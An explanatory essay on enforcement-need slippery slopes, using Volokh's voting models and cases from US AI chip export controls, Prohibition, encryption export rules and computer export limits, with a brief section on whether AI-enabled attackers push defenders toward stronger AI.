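# Enforcement-Need Slopes: How Evaded AI Rules Lead to Wider Ones, and Whether AI Attackers Force Defenders to Deploy Stronger AI

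## What an enforcement-need slope is

An enforcement-need slope is a process in which people evade a limited measure and the evasion raises support for a broader or stricter one. US policy on AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run large AI models, is a current example. The government restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, but some chips that left the United States legally reached China anyway. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, though it was not yet law, according to *US Congress moves closer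 to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Congress was close to expanding a limit on sales to certain buyers into a requirement to track advanced chips wherever they go abroad.

The term comes from *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh that sorts slippery slopes by how they work. The enforcement-need slope is one of several kinds.

### A claim about probability

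By Volokh's definition, a person who may well like decision A but opposes decision B faces a slippery slope if passing A makes other people materially more likely to adopt B. This is a causal claim that compares the chance of B if A passes with its chance if A were blocked in the same circumstances. If those chances are 30 percent and 10 percent, A creates a slippery slope toward B, even though B will probably never happen.

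Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, also from 2003, likewise argue that the first step makes the later one more likely, without making it inevitable or even very likely. They also distinguish the slippery-slope argument, which is a prediction, from the slippery-slope event, which is the slide itself. A persuasive argument can prevent the event. If lawmakers believe that A will lead to B, they may reject A, and then nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

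The opposite case, in which A passes and B follows, doesn't prove that A led to B, because B might have come anyway. Volokh explains in a footnote that he would have liked to include case studies of real slides but found it generally very hard to tell whether one legal change had caused another. The chip example shows the difficulty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces that month's push for tighter controls to a scandal over the relationship between the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. But this rival explanation also involves alleged evasion, since the woman was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

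An obvious objection to all slope claims is that if B is a bad idea, legislators can reject it when someone proposes it. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because the slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot help doing the wrong thing. Volokh answers that the people who decide on B are not the same group as those who supported A. A voter who wants A and dreads B has only one vote on B, and B can pass if adopting A persuades a minority of other voters, provided that minority is large enough to decide the outcome.

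### Positions 0, A and B

Volokh calls having no measure position 0, the limited measure position A, and the broader or more strictly enforced measure position B. His main example of an enforcement-need slope is a ban on marijuana, and a smaller example involves cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. The table lists the chip controls alongside both examples.

| Case | Position 0 | Position A | How people evade A | Position B |
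|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | Legal | A ban with light enforcement | They go on selling and using it | A ban with intrusive searches and strict penalties |
| Red-light cameras | No cameras | The driver in the photograph pays the fine | Drivers hide their faces with hats and sunglasses | The car's owner pays, whoever was driving |
| AI chips | No limit on sales | Sales to certain countries and users need a license | Buyers elsewhere pass the chips on | Exported chips must carry a means of checking where they are |

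In the marijuana case, position B is the same rule with stronger enforcement. In the other two cases, B also affects people who did nothing wrong. A car owner may be penalized for someone else's offense, and an honest foreign buyer has to accept a check on its chips.

Evasion in this sense need not be illegal. Volokh points out that a driver may lawfully wear a floppy hat, and that the resulting lack of proof about who was driving would create pressure to hold the car's owner liable. A rule can fail because people break it or because they find a way to stay outside its wording, and either can lead others to ask for a wider rule.

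For the slide to happen, some people must dislike an unenforced rule more than a strict one. Volokh describes voters who would rather leave marijuana legal, but who think that once a ban exists, open defiance of it teaches contempt for law in general. They like 0 best, B second and A least. This is called a multi-peaked preference because both extremes rank above the middle. His historical example is William Howard Taft, the former US president, who opposed Prohibition before its enactment because he thought it nearly impossible to enforce, and then became a zealot for enforcing it. Taft could have made this switch without changing his mind about alcohol, because the law had moved from 0 to A and he preferred B to A.

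Reaching B this way does not make it a mistake. Volokh thinks it fair to hold car owners liable, and regrets only that he defended the cameras in a newspaper article without warning readers where they might lead. A failing rule can also create pressure against B, since it may convince some former supporters that the whole approach is futile.

### Slopes of other kinds

An enforcement-need slope is an empirical slippery slope, though it is easy to mistake for a logical one. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey written for *Philosophy Compass*, distinguishes empirical arguments, which predict that A will lead to B, from logical ones, which claim that accepting A commits a person to accepting B. One type of logical argument claims that there is no principled distinction between A and B. For example, some opponents of voluntary euthanasia argue that the doctor must already judge that the patient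 would be better off dead, and that this judgment would equally justify killing a patient who cannot consent. Another type relies on vagueness, moving from A to B through steps so small that no single one seems to matter, and concluding that B must be acceptable if A is. Philosophers widely agree that this second type is invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might work as well as one of 30, but it does not follow that any speed is safe.

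The chip case has no such puzzle, because anyone can state the difference between refusing to sell a chip to a buyer in China and requiring a chip in Brazil to report its location. Volokh thinks the useful question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators will draw the line between A and B, and he accepts that a slide can happen even when the line is perfectly clear.

The two kinds often mix in practice, because people who see two cases as similar may come to treat them alike. The *Philosophy Compass* survey describes an experiment by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford in which participants judged, from the number of wild animal species in a region, whether it deserved the status of an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty. When participants who had said no learned that a region with a similar number had received the status, a significant number reversed their judgment. The experimenters conceded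 that counting species is very different from making moral decisions. The experiment shows slippage through changed categories, which an enforcement-need slope doesn't require, because the deciding voters may hold the same views throughout.

An enforcement-need slope can also be confused with what Volokh calls a cost-lowering slope, in which A makes B easier to carry out. His example is gun registration. Without a register, confiscating guns would mean searching every home, which would be very expensive and politically difficult. With one, the police know which homes to search, so some voters who opposed confiscation as impractical may come to support it. This slope depends on compliance with A, because confiscation becomes practical when owners register their guns. In an enforcement-need slope, people want B because A has failed.

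One policy can be on both slopes. If exporters must record who bought which chips, those records would make a later tracking rule easier to run, whether or not anyone had smuggled chips. But the two explanations predict different things. If evasion drives support for B, that support should rise when A visibly fails, and the people who change sides should cite the failure. If lower cost drives it, support should rise as the records and tools become available, even where buyers obey A.

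Some would not call any of this a slippery slope. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, objects that Volokh's definition covers every argument from bad consequences, and would reserve the name for cases in which one thing leads to another through a series of small, analogous steps. The move from sales limits to location checks hardly fits that description. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) defines the term more narrowly still, counting only the logical version as a distinct form of argument and treating the causal version as ordinary reasoning about consequences. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, finds no consensus on definitions. The label matters little here, but LaFollette also makes a more practical objection, that people turn to slippery slope arguments when they lack the evidence for a plain causal claim. Nobody needs such an argument to oppose a speed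 limit of 90 miles per hour, because there are data on speed and deaths. By that standard, a claim that smuggling produced the tracking bill needs the same support as any other causal claim, such as evidence of who changed position, when, and why.

### The terms of export control

An export control requires a government license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. A BIS license permits a given transaction and can limit where the goods may go and who may use them. After a controlled chip has been exported to Malaysia, sending it on to another country (a reexport) or passing it to another company within Malaysia (a transfer) may require a separate license.

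The US decides which chips to control partly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. Most such chips are in data centers, buildings that house many processors and the power and cooling equipment they need. A data center's owner may use the chips itself or rent them out.

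Diversion is the movement of a legally exported item to a place or user the license does not allow. It may involve a false end user, or a reseller who ships the goods onward. Location verification is meant to counter diversion by checking, technically or physically, that a chip is where it is supposed to be.

Remote access is a different problem because the chip never moves. A company in China can rent processors in a foreign data center and use them over a network, without owning or importing them. A location check would find the chip where the exporter said it would be. According to National Law Review (2026), a rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 extended the advanced-computing controls beyond physical shipment to computing power supplied through foreign data centers. Such a rule requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is and who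 owns or controls it before serving it. For example, the address of a subsidiary registered in Singapore would not reveal that its parent company is in Shanghai.

### The same pressure without a vote

A related argument about attacks on computer systems uses a few terms from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other users' files. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A machine stays exposed until someone installs the patch. Publishing a patch can help attackers in the meantime, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

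A defender can use an AI model that is good at finding vulnerabilities to find and patch a flaw, but an attacker can use it to find the same flaw and write an exploit, so it matters a great deal who has access to the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the hardware can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

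The second question is whether attackers with AI put defenders under the same kind of pressure that evasion puts on lawmakers. The positions carry over fairly well. At 0, nobody deploys a powerful new model. At A, developers release it only to chosen users, or defenders make do with weaker systems, while attackers get comparable abilities elsewhere. At B, defenders deploy the stronger AI widely. A hospital or bank might prefer that no such model existed, but still badly want it once attackers have one. Such a defender would rank 0 first, B second and A last, as Volokh's marijuana voters did.

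The differences are large, though. Thousands of organizations and the developers who supply them decide separately whether to move from A to B, without a legislative vote, so opponents have no single decision to block. The motive is fear of losses rather than anger at rule-breakers. This slope also leads to wider use of systems that some of their own users would rather not see deployed, whereas the chip slope leads to more restriction. Defenders have alternatives to stronger AI, such as installing patches faster or taking an exposed machine off the network, so whether attackers' AI forces them to deploy it depends on how well those alternatives work.

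## How a weakly enforced rule can win a majority for a strict one

A single voter like Taft cannot move the law from A to B. A group of such voters might, depending on its size and on how everyone else votes. Volokh uses a small voting model to work out when it can.

He begins with a case that has no slippery slope. Suppose that 30 percent of voters want no cameras on street corners (0), 40 percent want cameras that neither archive their footage nor recognize faces (A), and 30 percent want cameras that do both (B). Everyone has single-peaked preferences, which means that voters at either end prefer the middle to the opposite end. The 40 percent in the middle can vote with B's supporters to install the cameras, then with the opponents of cameras to block archiving and face recognition, so A is adopted and stays in place. A slippery slope from A to B becomes possible when some voters like A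 least.

### Six groups of voters

There are six ways to rank three options, so Volokh divides voters into six groups and gives each an invented share. He assumes that changing the law takes 55 percent of the vote rather than a bare majority, because a bill needs both houses of the legislature and the executive's signature, and because politics tends to favor the status quo. The table applies this to his marijuana example, with legal marijuana as 0, a light ban as A and a strict ban as B.

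| Group | Ranking, best first | Reasoning | Share (%) | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B | B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, A, B | The less restriction the better | 10 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0, B, A | A ban is bad, but contempt for the law is worse | 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | A, 0, B | Mild restriction is good, harsh enforcement very bad | 20 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | A, B, 0 | Mild restriction is good, no restriction very bad | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
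| 5 | B, 0, A | Marijuana is bad, but contempt for the law is worse | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | B, A, 0 | Marijuana is bad, so stop as much of it as possible | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total in favor | | | | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

A strict ban cannot pass directly, because only 50 percent prefer it to legal marijuana. A light ban passes with 60 percent. Once the light ban is law, the strict ban also gets 60 percent, because voters, whose rankings haven't changed, are now comparing it with a ban that people ignore. Afterwards only 50 percent would vote to make marijuana legal again and only 40 percent to return to the light ban, so the strict ban stays. Group 3, whose votes made the light ban possible, ends up with the outcome it likes least.

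The slide to the strict ban depends on group 2, the voters who think as Taft did. If their 20 percent joined group 1, which always wants as little restriction as possible, the light ban would still pass with 60 percent, but support for moving on to B, the strict ban, would fall from 60 percent to 40. The strict ban needs 55 percent, so losing six of group 2's 20 points would be enough to block it.

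Voters in group 4 prefer a strict ban to no ban, but they are satisfied once a light one passes. Passing the light ban (A) therefore raises the vote for the strict ban (B) by the size of group 2 minus the size of group 4, here 20 minus 10 percentage points. If the two groups traded shares, support for the strict ban would start at 60 percent and fall to 50 percent after the light ban passed, so the light ban would protect against the strict one. Volokh notes in a footnote that group 4 changes sides, but he tells moderates to ask only what fraction of B's present opponents would start backing it after A. They should also ask how many of B's present supporters would be satisfied with A.

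In a more extreme version, Volokh sets the six shares at 42, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 54 percent. The strict ban starts with 54 percent and just fails. The light ban passes with 56 percent because group 3 adds its 2 percent, and the strict ban then passes with 56 percent because group 2 adds its 2 percent. A return to legal marijuana would get only 46 percent. The slide needs very few multi-peaked voters here, but only because the strict ban already had majority support and was one point short of passing. Volokh finds this version less plausible than his main one and describes both as stylized.

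### When nobody mentions B until A has failed

In the table, everyone ranks the options knowing that the light ban will be lightly enforced, so evasion doesn't surprise them. Volokh also describes a version in which it does. At first nobody mentions a strict ban, and the choice seems to be between legal marijuana and a ban with mild penalties, which most people expect others to obey. Groups 1 and 2, with 30 percent of the vote, oppose the ban. The other 70 percent vote for it, including group 5, whose members would hate to see a ban flouted but don't expect that to happen.

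Then people ignore the ban, and someone proposes strict enforcement. Group 5 embraces the proposal. Group 2 accepts it reluctantly, since only 40 percent would vote to go back to legal marijuana. Together with group 6, they give B 60 percent. If people had obeyed the light ban, group 2 would have had no reason to want a strict one, and B would have had at most 40 percent. This version is closer to what people usually mean by an enforcement-need slope, because the evasion changes votes.

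Group 3 can now see that B may be next, and may propose a return to 0 before B comes to a vote. Volokh counts 50 percent support for that proposal, from groups 1, 2 and 3. The outcome then depends on group 5, which has 10 percent of the voters. It also prefers legal marijuana to a flouted ban, so it could raise support to 60 percent, but Volokh expects its members to hold out for B, their favorite, now that it is within reach.

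A can also fail because circumstances change. Volokh's example is a decision to send a few American troops to keep the peace in a foreign country with modest disorder. If the disorder turns into a full-scale war, the small mission is no longer feasible, and voters who would never have authorized a war at the start may prefer fighting one to withdrawing. He quotes Sucharipa-Behrmann and Franck, who write that when a preventive mission fails, the choices are to withdraw, to reinforce or to muddle through, and that public opinion sometimes will not tolerate withdrawal. The middle position fails here as it does in an enforcement-need slope, but this case is not one because nobody has evaded a rule.

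### Why people come to favor enforcement

People who dislike a law may still want the police to enforce it harshly. Volokh thinks this attitude is familiar enough to need little proof, and he gives seven reasons for it in a footnote.

Two of them concern the lawbreakers. People dislike seeing others break the law and get away with it, and this can distract them from whether the law was a good idea. A ban also changes who breaks it. When marijuana is banned, for example, the most law-abiding dealers leave the trade and criminals take their place, while some respectable users quit and others hide their use. Voters then imagine the typical dealer or user as much less sympathetic than before.

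People also rely on rules of thumb. Someone who thinks most laws are good may presume that more enforcement is usually better than less, a presumption Volokh calls the enforcement heuristic. Such a person might oppose a marijuana ban because it changes the status quo, then support strict enforcement once the ban is in place, without ever forming a firm view of marijuana. Another rule of thumb is the persistence heuristic, the belief that people should keep pursuing a goal once they have set it. Those who follow it tend to treat failure as a reason to try harder and to look down on anyone who gives up.

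Politicians also have their own reasons to tighten a law that people are flouting. Voters value persistence in a leader, so backing away from the law tends to look like failure, while stepping up enforcement looks admirable. Leaders may also fear that admitting a mistake will discredit them, and voters and legislators may not admit the mistake even to themselves. It is easier to say that the idea was good and needs somewhat stricter enforcement. Volokh concedes that persistence sometimes comes to look like folly, as when open violation of Prohibition led many people to favor repeal.

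His remaining reason is that passing A may change people's views so that B becomes their first choice. This differs from the process in the table, where group 2 still likes legal marijuana best. It also makes B more secure, because people who have come to like B best will not vote to repeal it.

The footnote contains no data on how common any of these attitudes are, but there is some evidence that many people do rank the middle option last. In national surveys reported in *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences*, many Americans preferred both a liberal and a conservative alternative to the moderate status quo when current policy seemed to handle a problem badly. They wanted the government to do something. Such preferences became more common when outside events made the problem seem more serious, and they were less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal.

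This fits the version of the model in which A has visibly failed. But the surveys compared left-wing and right-wing policies rather than no enforcement and strict enforcement. They also suggest that marijuana is not the best example, since voters disagree about whether the law should discourage its use at all. A rule whose purpose most legislators share, such as keeping advanced chips away from a rival country's military, would be a more likely candidate.

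### Four questions for moderates

Volokh wants voters like those in group 3 to ask four questions before they support A. What enforcement problems might arise? What new proposal might become more popular as a way to solve them? Is that proposal harmful and likely enough to justify opposing A? Can anything make it less likely? He had not asked these questions when he defended red-light cameras in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2001.

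Under the system he defended, the authorities mail each ticket to the car's registered owner, who can show in court that the person in the photograph is someone else or name the driver in writing. Readers of the article pointed out that drivers could disguise themselves. Both this problem and its remedy were predictable. The license plate would still identify the car, since covering it is generally illegal and a police officer may notice, so the law could make the owner pay whoever was driving.

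Before the cameras arrive, many people might think it unfair to fine a car's owner for someone else's driving. Once the cameras are in use, some of those people may be more annoyed that disguised drivers escape a fine everyone else pays. If these people hold the deciding votes, owner liability passes.

On the third question, Volokh defends owner liability by pointing out that parking tickets already work this way. He thinks it is especially fair if the penalty is a civil fine that cannot cost owners their driving licenses. For people who object on principle to punishing one person for another's act, he suggests a deal in which the law that permits the cameras also prohibits owner liability. A later legislature could repeal that prohibition, but the promise might still carry some moral or political weight. A constitutional right would give a stronger guarantee. He argues that if courts firmly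 protected gun ownership, for example, some gun owners could accept registration with less fear that it would lead to confiscation.

Where no guarantee is available, voters who foresee the next step can reject a measure that most of them want. Suppose every voter in the marijuana example realizes that a light ban will lead to a strict one. A vote for the light ban is then in effect a vote for the strict one, so the light ban gets 50 percent and fails, even though 60 percent would prefer a light ban to none. Volokh calls this kind of loss the slippery slope inefficiency.

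Most voters don't have time to work out the risk. He thinks it is rational for them to look at who is proposing A, and to be wary if that group wants to follow it with a B they dislike. But he warns that this habit could make the inefficiency worse and lead people to attack a proposal's supporters instead of debating its merits.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 55 percent threshold matters because the law can slide to B and stay there only if B fails when it is proposed directly and repeal fails afterwards. Under a 55 percent rule, B fails if fewer than 55 percent prefer it to 0, and repeal fails if more than 45 percent do. The public must therefore be almost evenly divided between the strict measure and no measure. Under simple majority rule, it would have to be exactly tied.

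In Volokh's main example, voters split exactly evenly between the strict ban and legal marijuana. Suppose one percent of the voters moved from group 6 to group 1 and a bare majority could change the law. The light ban would pass with 59 percent, the strict ban would replace it with 59 percent, and legal marijuana would return with 51 percent. The sequence, called a Condorcet cycle, could then begin again. Volokh points out that the supermajority rule in his example prevents this.

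*The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* (Lister, 2006) also concludes that the model needs some "stickiness" in the political system, because otherwise the voters who switched to B would help vote the law back to 0. This stickiness can come from something other than a voting rule. Lister observes that once many same-sex couples have married, even some people who opposed same-sex marriage will be reluctant to declare them unmarried.

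A slope can overcome a larger majority if preferences change along the way. In Volokh's detailed version of the street-camera example, 58 percent of voters initially prefer no cameras to cameras with archiving and face recognition. B still survives after it passes, because 18 percent of all voters objected only to the cost, and they have no reason to take the cameras down once the government has spent the money. The marijuana example includes no such change. If a clear majority preferred legal marijuana to a strict ban, the ban could last only if some of them changed their minds, or if repealing a law were harder than passing one.

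Other models drop the assumption of fixed preferences. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes one by Grofman in which voters average their ideal position with the existing one, so that any change in the law also changes how they vote. The people deciding may change too, and then a slide can happen without multi-peaked voters. Lister imagines a legislature that unanimously wants gun registration and opposes confiscation, which it believes to be unconstitutional. It doesn't realize that the courts would allow confiscation once a register exists. A later legislature unanimously favors confiscation and imposes it.

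Group 2's voters care about how much a law restricts people and also about how openly people defy it. Their ranking looks strange only because the model puts the options on a single line from lenient to strict. Suppose one of these voters gives a light ban 1 point of dislike, a strict ban 2 points, and open defiance 3 points. If strict enforcement ends the defiance, legal marijuana gets 0 points, the strict ban gets 2, and the light ban gets 4 (1 for the ban and 3 for the defiance), which produces group 2's ranking. If the defiance continues under the strict ban, that ban gets 5 points and the voter prefers the light one. So group 2 will support B only if its members think B will work better than A did, and A's failure may make them doubt that. They would also need B less if someone found a milder way to reduce the defiance.

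Volokh says the order of votes makes no difference in the marijuana example, as long as every possible change eventually comes to a vote. That is correct for his numbers, because only A can pass from 0, only B can pass from A, and nothing can pass from B. But it assumes that A can become law before anyone has to vote on B. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* similarly describes Anglo-American legislative procedure as a series of votes on amendments, in which each approved amendment changes the status quo for the next vote.

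Suppose instead that a legislature first chooses which ban to consider and then votes once on whether to enact it. The strict ban beats the light one by 60 to 40 but gets only 50 percent against legal marijuana, so it fails and marijuana stays legal. The slide is therefore easier when B comes up years after A than when both are considered together.

### Objections to reasoning this way

Van der Burg's 1991 article makes a version of the objection that legislators can simply reject B when the time comes. Volokh replies that a majority may still be able to stop B after A has passed, but may no longer want to. In the marijuana example, only 40 percent still oppose the strict ban once the light one is in force.

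A more cynical objection is that people who warn about the slope don't really care about it and simply oppose the first step. Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* lists this among three common complaints. His 2003 article had already accepted that some speakers dislike both A and B. But their argument is meant for listeners who like A and dislike B, and those listeners still have to decide whether the risk is real, whatever the speakers' motives.

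The charge that voters will reason badly about slopes is harder to answer. David Enoch argued in 2001 that people are bad at telling sound slippery slope arguments from unsound ones, and should therefore generally reject both. David Sklansky, a colleague of Volokh's, suggested that because people have trouble foreseeing indirect effects, they might do better judging a decision by its immediate results. Volokh answers that voters can use simple rules of thumb and take cues from interest groups that have more time to study policy.

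This is only a partial answer, since an interest group may have its own reasons to exaggerate the danger. Moderates would also need at least a rough idea of the sizes of groups 2 and 4, and a few percentage points could change the result. Volokh suggests that a survey, or general political knowledge, might sometimes show that too few voters have multi-peaked preferences for a slide to be likely. He also says his analysis badly needs empirical research.

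Another colleague, Robert Goldstein, raises an ethical objection. He thinks it entirely proper to oppose a measure because its underlying principle would also justify something worse, but he suggests that some purely tactical voting may violate a duty citizens owe one another to cooperate in solving common problems. Volokh accepts some such ethical limits for judges but not for voters. He thinks voters may use any strategy short of illegality or fraud to defeat a B they think is wrong.

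Lister takes a stricter view, proposing a presumption against deciding on slippery slope grounds that voters could set aside only under fairly strict conditions. He argues that someone who votes against a good measure for fear that other citizens will draw the wrong lesson from it distrusts them and denies everyone the chance to learn from experience. Such voting also spreads conflict, because people who disagree only about B now have to fight about A too. One condition for setting the presumption aside is a good reason to believe that nothing can remove the slope. Opponents of owner liability, for example, would have to try for a deal that rules it out before they could justify voting against the cameras.

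## When a failing rule is tightened and when it is repealed

When people evade a rule, lawmakers have options besides tightening it. If drivers ignore a speed limit of 20 miles per hour on a residential street, the council can tighten the rule by raising the fine or posting more police. It can replace the limit with speed bumps, which work whether or not anyone is watching. It can also leave the sign up and tolerate the speeding, or repeal the limit.

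Tightening a rule moves the law from A to B. Replacing it may do the same if the new measure affects more people, as speed bumps do when they slow ambulances. Repealing it returns the law to 0. A government may try several of these in turn, or drop part of a rule and keep the rest, as the US did with its chip controls in 2025.

### Why the order of votes can decide the outcome

In Volokh's marijuana example, only 40 percent of voters would repeal the light ban once it is in force. Group 3, with 20 percent of the vote, still likes a light ban best. But suppose its members watch people ignore the ban and decide that a failed ban is worse than none. They would then rank legal marijuana first, the light ban second and the strict ban last. Volokh does not work out this case, so the arithmetic below extends his table, using his shares and his 55 percent threshold.

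| Law in force | Proposal | Groups in favor | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light ban | Legalize | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 60 |
| Light ban | Strict ban | 2, 5, 6 | 60 |
| Legal | Light ban | 4, 6 | 40 |
| Legal | Strict ban | 4, 5, 6 | 50 |
| Strict ban | Legalize | 1, 2, 3 | 50 |
| Strict ban | Light ban | 1, 3, 4 | 40 |

Either repeal or tightening can now pass, and neither can be undone afterwards, so whichever comes to a vote first wins. Groups 2 and 5 would support either proposal because they like the light ban least. Whoever sets the legislature's agenda therefore chooses the outcome, whereas the order of votes made no difference in Volokh's original table.

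This assumes that people vote for any improvement on the current law. If group 5 expects a later vote on the strict ban, it may oppose repeal, which then gets 50 percent and fails. If group 2 expects a later vote on repeal, it may oppose the strict ban, which then gets 40 percent and also fails. If both groups do this, the light ban survives even though only the 10 percent in group 4 like it best, so a legislature can end up tolerating evasion without choosing to.

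### An older theory of escalating rules

Austrian school economists, who generally favor free markets, had a theory of escalating rules long before Volokh. Ludwig von Mises gave an example in *Middle-of-the-Road Policy Leads to Socialism*, a 1950 lecture excerpted by the Mises Institute. A government wants poor families to have more milk, so it caps the price below the market level. The farmers with the highest costs now lose money on milk and switch to butter, cheese or meat, which leaves less milk than before.

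The government can lift the cap. If it keeps the cap and still wants the milk, it has to cap the prices of what dairy farmers buy, so they can produce milk without a loss. The supply of those goods then falls for the same reason, and the government has to cap the prices of their inputs too. Mises thought a government that kept extending the caps would end up controlling all production.

The farmers in this example obey the price cap and make something else, so the pressure for a second rule comes from a shortage rather than from defiance, as it does in Volokh's account. The second rule's supporters may be the same people who wanted the first one, and they only need to keep wanting cheap milk, not to have multi-peaked preferences. An enforcement-need slope, by contrast, depends on people like those in group 2, who never wanted the first rule.

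Mises doesn't explain why the government keeps the cap instead of lifting it. Ikeda (2016) makes this criticism in *The Misesian Paradox* and suggests that the reason is partly ignorance. In a complex economy, it is hard to trace a shortage to the rule that caused it. Each new rule also distorts the prices people rely on for information, which makes the cause even harder to see.

Rizzo and Whitman also think escalation can happen without anyone understanding the cause. Voters need only dislike the result and believe another rule will help. In their main example, a country starts paying for everyone's healthcare out of taxes. Taxpayers now bear the cost of other people's overeating, so some come to support diet rules they would previously have opposed, even though their values haven't changed.

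If ignorance drives the escalation, explaining that the price cap caused the shortage should weaken support for more caps. A similar explanation would have little effect on group 2, whose members already know that the ban led to the defiance. They support stricter enforcement because they don't have the votes for repeal.

The two accounts overlap. Reviewing Ikeda's 1997 book on the subject for the Independent Institute, Randall Holcombe lists three ways one intervention leads to another. The government may close loopholes that people use to avoid the rule, which is an enforcement-need slope or close to it. People may also demand new rules when the first one falls short of its goal, or when it has side effects that nobody connects with it.

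Ikeda's *The Dynamics of Interventionism* (2004) also counts periods when government shrinks relative to the market as part of the interventionist process. According to Holcombe, this can happen when the whole system collapses, or when people remove the rules that do the most obvious harm, as the US did when it deregulated airlines and long-distance telephone service. A theory that allows for both growing and shrinking government is hard to refute, and Ikeda himself asks whether his version protects Mises's claim from contrary evidence.

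It also does little to predict whether a particular rule will be tightened or repealed. Rizzo and Whitman give one general reason to expect tightening to last, that reversing a policy is often costly. The history of Prohibition suggests that this reason has limits.

### Prohibition: tightened in 1929, repealed in 1933

In October 1919 Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce the constitutional ban on alcohol. The act prohibited making and selling alcoholic drinks but not drinking them. A first conviction could bring a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Amendments & Statutes*.

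The federal courts could not handle the number of Prohibition cases, so they held "bargain days", when defendants pleaded guilty in exchange for a light fine or a short sentence. Two-thirds of convicted violators received only a fine, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Prohibition Act (1919)*.

Congress responded by tightening the law. In February 1929 the Senate voted 65 to 18 for a bill by Senator Wesley Jones of Washington, and the House passed it by 284 to 90. Jones said the bill was meant for rich bootleggers who were getting off with light fines and short sentences, according to the United Press Association's *Reaching After Big Bootlegger*. The Jones Act raised the maximum penalty to a $10,000 fine and five years in prison, even for a first offense. Time's *Prohibition* pointed out that this made every violation a felony. But the U.S. Congress (1929) added that judges should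 distinguish casual violations from habitual selling.

This looks like an enforcement-need slope, because the bill's sponsor justified it by pointing to the failure of the existing penalties. But the harsher law did not bring compliance, and by 1930 federal prisons held nearly twice as many people as they had room for. Enforcement then began to decline as the Depression set in. In February 1933 the Senate voted 63 to 23 to propose repeal, and the states completed the process on 5 December. Within five years the country had tightened the rule, begun to tolerate evasion, and then repealed the rule.

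In Volokh's table, a strict ban survives because only 50 percent would vote to end it. Prohibition was repealed even though that required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The difference may be that the table assumes strict enforcement works. If people flout the strict ban as well, group 5, which hates open defiance, may join groups 1, 2 and 3, raising support for repeal to 60 percent. This also goes a step beyond Volokh's own arithmetic.

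It is hard to say how much of the shift came from the failure of enforcement, because other things had also changed. The Depression made taxes on legal alcohol more attractive, and the elections of 1930 and 1932 removed many members of the Congress that had passed the Jones Act, including Jones himself. Repeal also partly replaced the national ban with state rules, because states could still ban alcohol or require sellers to have a license.

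### Encryption: a broader rule that failed to pass

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. The limit was meant to keep foreign communications readable to US intelligence agencies, but it also made the exported products weak. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

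Much of the avoidance was legal. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, a free program with much longer keys, took its source code to Europe in printed books. Volunteers there scanned the pages and turned them back into working software. Foreign companies also wrote their own programs. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US.

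The Clinton administration first tried a different approach. From the end of 1996, it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that would let the authorities obtain a user's key. In September 1997, the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required similar access in products sold inside the US. A limit on exports had led to a proposal to control encryption at home, which largely fits the idea of an enforcement-need slope. But another House committee rejected a similar proposal that month, and neither became law.

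The government loosened the controls instead, dropping the key recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it began allowing companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Foreign competition was one reason, since US companies complained that the controls cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. By 1999 more than half the House had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls. That May, a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

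### Computers: limits that ordinary machines overtook

The US also limited exports of powerful computers, measuring their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table gives the level above which exporting a computer to a group of countries that included China and Russia required a license.

| Change announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
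|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

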